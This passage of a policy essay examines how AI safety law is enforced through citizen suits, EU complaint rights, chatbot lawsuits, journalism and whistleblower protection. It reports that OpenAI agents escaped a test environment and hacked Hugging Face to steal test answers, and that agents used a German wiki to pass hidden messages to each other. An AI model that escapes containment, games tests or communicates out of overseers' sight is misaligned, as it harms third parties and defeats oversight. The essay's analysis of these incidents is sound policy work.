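AI safety cases would often fail this test. Suppose a missing safeguard raises the yearly chance of a disaster that would kill a million Americans from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. That adds 2,000 expected deaths a year, but the extra risk to any one of 340 million Americans is about 1 in 170,000. A judge could easily find that risk too small and too remote to count as an injury, and every other American could make the same claim.

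A large group might be able to sue by adding up its members' risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group sue over a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 200,000, because two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably fall ill. But in 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar statistical argument in a case about forests. It also ruled in 2024 that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions, so the Midas Project could not rely on the cost of its own research.

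Congress cannot remove these limits by declaring that anyone may sue. The Supreme Court rejected a broad claim of that kind in 1992, saying that such suits would give the courts the president's duty to see that the laws are carried out. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, which gave the president more control over enforcement, a broad federal right to sue AI companies would probably face the same challenge.

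State courts do not have to follow the federal rules on standing. A state legislature could therefore let a watchdog enforce a law like SB 53 in the state's own courts, unless Congress displaced the law.

### What European groups can do

Non-profits have a stronger position in European privacy law. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone whose data a company misuses can complain to a regulator. If the regulator does not handle the complaint, or does not report on its progress within three months, they can take the regulator to court.

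A case under an earlier privacy law showed how useful a right to sue can be. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained to Ireland's regulator about Facebook's transfers of his data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate, so he challenged the refusal in court. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor, which thousands of companies relied on for such transfers.

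Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to complain or sue for them. Schrems's organisation, noyb, used this right in 2025 for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. Countries may also let non-profits act without anyone's authorisation, though not to claim compensation. Germany lets consumer groups do this, and in 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that one such group could sue Meta without first identifying an affected user.

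The AI Act gives complainants weaker rights. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national market surveillance authority, even if the breach has not affected them. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article sets no deadline for an answer and gives the complainant no right to a decision. For general-purpose models, only companies that build products on another developer's model have a formal right under the Act to complain to the AI Office. A campaign group can still send the office evidence, but the Act does not require the office to reply.

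Consumer groups have a better option under the Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023. It lets approved organisations sue over breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act, when those breaches "harm or may harm" consumers as a group. A group that only wants a court to stop a breach does not have to prove that any consumer lost anything. This avoids the problem in *TransUnion*, but the breach must still threaten consumers. A developer whose model endangered only hospitals' computer systems might argue that the directive did not apply.

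The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who had already suffered harm. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised product liability law partly fills the gap. It covers software, allows similar orders for evidence and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Victims can use it to claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for a danger that has not yet caused harm.

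### Lawsuits over chatbot harm

People with injuries of their own have been able to bring their cases to court. In February 2026 a California judge combined twelve suits against OpenAI from around the state. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, encouraged suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In November it was still unclear whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

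A court can act quickly when one person faces an obvious danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued. Within days of the suit, a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing and to give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

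Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several similar ones. The settlement gave the families certainty but left no final ruling for other courts to follow.

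OpenAI will probably argue that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, that users were in crisis before they opened the app and that it has since added safeguards, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In a case about a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Many plaintiffs will have difficulty proving causation, because a chat log can show what the model told someone but not what that person would have done without it.

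Governments can bring such cases without an injury of their own. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to children while hiding its risks and suppressing internal warnings. Florida wants civil penalties and a ban on collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Prosecutors are running a separate criminal investigation into the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT.

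Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, mostly under consumer protection laws. The same approach had worked against Meta, which agreed in August to a settlement of up to $18 billion over its platforms' effects on children. Meta also promised stronger protections and soon urged its competitors to adopt similar ones (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

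State attorneys general are therefore already doing some of what advocates want civil society to do, but they choose which cases to bring. Seven of the eight October suits came from Republican attorneys general, and most of their complaints concern harm to ordinary users, which voters easily understand. A missing assessment of loss-of-control risk attracts less sympathy, and a non-profit would be more likely than an attorney general to sue over it.

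### What a lawsuit can uncover

Before an American trial, each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its witnesses under oath. This process, called discovery, can uncover material that a regulator never thought to request. The AI Office asks whether a developer met its duties under the AI Act, while a lawyer for a grieving family asks which employees knew that ChatGPT was encouraging suicidal users, whom they told and why the company released the model anyway. Internal messages could prove or disprove Florida's claim that OpenAI suppressed warnings.

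Discovery can also produce evidence on a large scale. In a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. Authors in another copyright case asked in December 2024 for documents about models still in development, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. OpenAI objected that the request was burdensome and irrelevant.

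A judge can also order a company to hand over information it has withheld. Bonta says OpenAI answered his investigative subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, although it admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. Now that he has sued, he can ask the court to order fuller answers and to penalise OpenAI if it refuses.

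The public may see little of this evidence, because courts often let companies mark documents as confidential, and a settlement can end a case before anyone presents the documents at trial. Discovery also lets companies request private information from plaintiffs. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had asked the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, for a list of the people who attended his memorial. Some families may decide not to sue if they expect requests like this.

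### The record of private enforcement

The US Clean Water Act has let private citizens sue polluters since 1972. If they win, a court can order the polluter to stop and to pay penalties to the government. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed an environmental group to sue because its members had stopped swimming and fishing in a river out of reasonable fear of a factory's discharges. The group did not have to prove that the discharges had damaged the river.

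Citizen suits would add little if governments responded by enforcing less themselves. *Private Citizen Suits and Public Enforcement* (2010), by the economists Christian Langpap and Jay Shimshack, found that the suits seemed to displace some government inspections but led to more government sanctions. Inspectors may have seen less need to visit places that campaigners were watching, while a suit may have made it harder for an agency to ignore a violation.

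Losing inspections would probably do more harm in AI. A campaigner can often prove a water-pollution violation from the polluter's published figures, but AI developers publish much less. SB 53 exempts reports of serious incidents from the state's public-records law, according to CalMatters. A watchdog could not replace an inspector who saw those reports, though it could enforce duties that anyone can check, such as publishing a risk rating.

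A more dramatic example is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, which requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints or scans of people's faces. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was intentional or reckless. In 2019 the state's supreme court let a mother sue a theme park that had taken her teenage son's thumbprint, although she claimed no harm beyond the violation itself.

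The law has forced large companies to pay. Facebook settled a face-recognition case for $650 million, and later in 2021 it announced that it would shut down the system and delete more than a billion people's face data, though other pressures may have contributed. The clearest success was against Clearview AI, which has reportedly paid none of its European fines. The American Civil Liberties Union and several community groups sued it in Illinois, and in a 2022 settlement it agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies across the United States.

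Texas has a similar biometric law, but only its attorney general can enforce it. He brought his first case under it in 2022, against Meta, when private plaintiffs in Illinois had already been suing companies for years. Meta settled two years later for $1.4 billion, more than twice what it had paid in Illinois.

Illinois also shows what can go wrong. In 2023 its supreme court ruled that a company commits a new violation every time it scans the same person. The fast-food chain White Castle, which had about 9,500 workers using fingerprint scanners, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. One payment of $1,000 to each worker would have come to $9.5 million. Legislators changed the law in 2024 so that repeated scans of the same person count as one violation.

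### Preventing abusive lawsuits

A plaintiff can make money from a weak case because defending against it is expensive. Suppose a suit demands $10 million, has a 10 percent chance of success and would cost the company $3 million to defend. If the company fights, it will lose $4 million on average, so it is better off settling for $3.5 million even though it would probably win. A small developer might have to settle because it could not afford the defence.

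The Clean Water Act reduces this problem by sending penalties to the government, although winning plaintiffs can recover their legal costs. Lawyers may still pursue a weak case for the fees, so the government gets 45 days to review a proposed settlement. An AI law could go further and let non-profits seek only an order to comply. It could also exempt small developers, as SB 53 does for most of its duties.

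Under the Clean Water Act, a citizen must also normally give the company and the government 60 days' notice before suing. If the government is already pursuing the violation diligently in court, the citizen cannot bring a separate suit. These rules give officials the first chance to act but don't let them block a case by doing nothing. Sixty days would be too long if a model posed an immediate danger, so an AI law would need an exception for emergencies.

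A company could use the notice period to fix the problem, which is usually the best outcome. But an AI developer could also use it to rewrite the promise it had broken. To prevent this, the law could require courts to judge each release by the framework in force when the model came out.

Inconsistent rulings are harder to avoid. The eight states that sued in October filed in eight separate courts. Reuters reported that they also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values. Eight judges could easily disagree about what "aligned with human values" means, and none has technical staff to advise them. California could at least send every SB 53 case to one court, much as it has combined the chatbot suits, and let the judge appoint independent experts.

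A legislature that wanted to try citizen suits could begin with duties to publish, and leave judgments about a model's abilities to the attorney general until better tests exist. The Midas Project's two accusations illustrate the difference. A judge could decide the September accusation by reading OpenAI's framework and looking for the missing ratings, and could then order the company to publish them. The February accusation would require expert evidence about how long a model could work alone, which even OpenAI had no definitive way to measure.

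## What journalists and whistleblowers bring to light

Anyone could see that risk ratings were missing from OpenAI's website, but most wrongdoing inside a company is not visible to the public. Regulators, auditors and courts often start work only after an employee or reporter has shown them where to look.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholders' lawsuits and left out cases that courts dismissed or companies settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed the fraud.

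| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
| --- | --- |
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Regulators of the company's own industry | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes catching fraud, together exposed no more cases than employees did. Weighting each case by its fines and settlements raises the journalists' share to 24 percent, so they matter most in the biggest scandals.

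These figures are approximate. Nearly all the companies settled without admitting anything, and the study can't include frauds nobody discovered. Some reporters may also have had a secret tip from an employee, in which case 17 percent is too low for the employees' share.

Employees are well placed to expose fraud because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to search for it. But speaking up often damages their careers. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 percent said that their employer had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client. Only journalists clearly gained, because those who broke a story were more likely to move to a better job.

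Financial rewards encourage employees to report fraud. Under US law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers, and successful whistleblowers in the study collected $46.7 million on average. Such rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the job protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

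A regulator with few staff should make it easy and worthwhile for employees to come forward. One engineer who knows which test failed can save the EU AI Office weeks of reading documents. The office might also do better by staying in regular contact with developers than by waiting for a scandal, since industry regulators exposed almost twice as many frauds as the SEC.

Whistleblower rewards would be harder to arrange for AI. A 15 percent reward would be $90 million from a $600 million European fine, but only $150,000 from California's maximum fine of $1 million, much less than some AI employees hold in company shares. If a danger breaks no law, there is no fine from which to pay a reward.

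### When the local newspaper closes

Reporters may also prevent some violations by making companies expect exposure. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examined 26,450 violations of federal rules at 10,647 workplaces owned by listed US companies. It compared workplaces in areas that lost a newspaper with workplaces elsewhere, including others owned by the same company. In the three years after a closure, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent relative to the comparison group.

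One extra violation for every 90 or so is a small change. The larger rise in penalties suggests that the violations also became more serious.

Economic decline might cause a town to lose its newspaper and also weaken its safety standards. To check this, Heese and colleagues looked at closures caused by the spread of Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising from newspapers, and again found more misconduct. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper and at well-known companies, as one would expect if reporters' attention deterred misconduct. The study includes only violations that officials detected, so if newspapers also help officials find violations, the true increase was larger.

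A small regulator has more work and less help when reporters disappear. The finding is more worrying for obscure companies that release powerful models than for the leading AI developers, which get plenty of coverage. A regulator could make up for the missing coverage by using some of its inspection time on developers that few reporters follow.

### One press release or 210 inspections

Regulators can also create publicity themselves. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, began sending local news outlets and trade publications press releases about workplaces whose penalties reached a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. A workplace just below the cutoff is probably much like one just above it, but only the second would get a press release, so comparing what happened around them afterwards is close to an experiment.

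*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used this cutoff and found that other workplaces complied better and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much. Violations fell by 73 percent at other companies within about three miles, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, also titled *Regulation by shaming* (2020). An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48 percent. A press release has the effect of so many inspections mainly because it reaches many employers at once, while an inspector visits one.

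An AI regulator with few staff would benefit from publishing serious findings, but it would still need inspectors. OSHA had to inspect a workplace and impose a large penalty before it had anything to announce.

The effect also appeared only where unions were strong. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared what their workers would do with the news. Few AI researchers belong to a union, but rival companies compete to hire them, so the risk that they will leave might have a similar effect.

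### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's employees showed in 2024 that they had some of this leverage. On 17 May the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign although nearly $2 million was at stake, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

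Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms. Vox then published company documents, with his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the promise.

No regulator had made OpenAI act. Publicity worked quickly because the problem was a contract that OpenAI could drop without losing much, and because the company needed to keep and recruit researchers who were reading the same news. Publicity would probably have achieved less if OpenAI had needed to withdraw a profitable model.

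The reporting also encouraged others to speak out. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks the employees feared were not illegal. In July, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements unlawfully discouraged staff from talking to regulators. A year after the first report, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

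### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025 Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of internal Meta rules on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, said that these passages were mistakes and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

Reuters published its report on 14 August. The next day Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and asked Meta for earlier drafts of the rules and the names of the people responsible. Later that month, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies to warn them about harming children, and Meta said it would train its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers. On 11 September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they tested their chatbots and limited harm to young users.

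The leaked document showed what Meta allowed its chatbots to do, but not how often they had done it with children. Meta also wrote in it that the examples were not necessarily ideal answers. Readers could easily have concluded that such conversations were common, and nobody outside Meta had the records to check. The FTC could demand those records, though it might never have thought to ask about the rules if Reuters had not published them.

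### The breach of Hugging Face

The events of July 2026 became public in a different way. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model with some of its safeguards switched off. Its AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers.

Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, OpenAI said on 21 July that the attacking agents were its own. The first public accounts therefore came from the victim and the developer, not from a reporter or a regulator.

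Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the AI Act, objected that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). A group representing small technology companies complained that Europe's response had been "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

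Benifei had good reason to object. A company that writes its own account decides when to publish it and which questions to answer. A regulator that first learns of a break-in from a blog has also lost the chance to ask early questions, such as whether the same agents had entered other systems.

In the AI Office's defence, its powers to investigate and punish did not start until 2 August. The law also may not have required OpenAI to tell it anything. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, and OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was never released.

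*OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff described the breach at a security conference on 5 August and that the company published an official report on its failures three weeks later. The AI Office, which had begun sending formal requests to developers in August, later asked OpenAI about the incident, and California sued in November. These official steps depended on the earlier disclosure.

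Two other incidents suggest that Benifei's complaint was about more than one blog post. OpenAI agents spent two months using a dormant German wiki to pass messages to each other, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, but OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company said anything, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and filed a report with the European Commission. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so the public cannot judge whether OpenAI met its duty to report without undue delay.

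In the other case, known as RubyGems, the Commission said OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. That may have been legal, because the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it.

### Protection for people who speak up

Regulators cannot rely on companies to report every incident, so they also need reports from employees. People who work with AI developers can report suspected breaches to the AI Office through a confidential channel. EU law forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of the AI Act. It also protects those who go to the press if officials have failed to act within a set period, usually three months, or if the public is in imminent danger.

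These rules help an engineer in Paris more than one in San Francisco. Both can use the channel, but a European court would find it hard to give the American engineer her job back.

California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers from being punished for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of the law or a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also give employees a way to report anonymously within the company. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

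That last rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her concerns. She disputes the reason it gave, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

SB 53's whistleblower protections have two large gaps. They cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so a programmer who happened to discover a danger might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that legislators narrowed eligibility in late amendments. The danger must also be catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, unless the employee is reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. An employee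 who feared that a model could help criminals shut down one hospital might not know whether the law protected her without guessing how many patients would die.

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more dangers. It would protect employees across the country who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if what they report is legal. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes into private arbitration.

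The bill has been before the Senate since May 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version had become law by late August.

Although Kokotajlo signed the coalition letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published in September 2026, the letter does not include whistleblower protection in its minimum demands, only among other measures that deserve attention. That low priority is surprising, because the compulsory audits the letter demands would work better if employees could safely tell an auditor what to look for. But Dyck and colleagues' findings suggest that job protection alone may change little, and neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill offers a reward.

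### Pressure to keep quiet

Confidentiality agreements legitimately protect companies from employees taking training methods to a rival, which can do real damage. They become a problem when they are so broad that employees cannot tell whether warning a regulator would break them. A law can fix this fairly easily by making such agreements unenforceable when employees report to officials, as SB 53 does for the employees it covers.

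Critics outside a company can come under pressure too. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy delivered his at home during dinner, and that in it OpenAI asked for private messages about SB 53, which Encode was then supporting. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI used his to request a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

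OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether they were working with Musk. He pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case and said such subpoenas were normal in litigation. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

OpenAI could reasonably ask whether a rival who was suing it was paying its critics, but a question about funding would have been enough. Its subpoenas went much further by asking for a list of journalists and former employees. A worried engineer might not contact a watchdog if OpenAI could later obtain her name. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great.

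Companies can also sue their critics. A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a case whose main purpose is to exhaust a critic with legal costs. In 2023 Musk's social network, X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech there. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech.

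California law lets a defendant ask a judge to throw out such a case early and make the other side pay the legal bill. The EU has adopted similar rules for cases that cross borders. These protections would have done little to help Encode and the Midas Project, because OpenAI had not sued either group.

### Where publicity needs official power

Journalists choose stories that readers will care about, much as attorneys general choose cases that voters understand. This fits the economic studies, in which journalists mostly exposed the biggest frauds and newspapers mostly restrained the best-known companies. A regulator that only followed the news would therefore neglect dull but dangerous failures, such as poor protection of model weights.

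Leaks can also cause harm. A full account of how an agent escaped from its test environment would help other developers fix similar weaknesses, but it could also show criminals a method. An employee who isn't sure what is safe to publish can give the details to a regulator in confidence, which is another reason to have a regulator that employees trust to act.

The main limit on reporters is that a company can decline to answer them. Reuters established that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks but could not make them explain the delay. The AI Office can demand an explanation and seek a fine if the answer is false.

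Reporters in turn rely on officials, because much of what they learn about companies comes from court filings, inspection records and announcements of fines. Few of these exist for AI so far. SB 53 keeps developers' incident reports out of the public record, and the European Commission has not published OpenAI's answers about Hugging Face. The Commission could publish them without the trade secrets and security details once its inquiry ends, and reporters and former employees could then point out anything OpenAI had left out.
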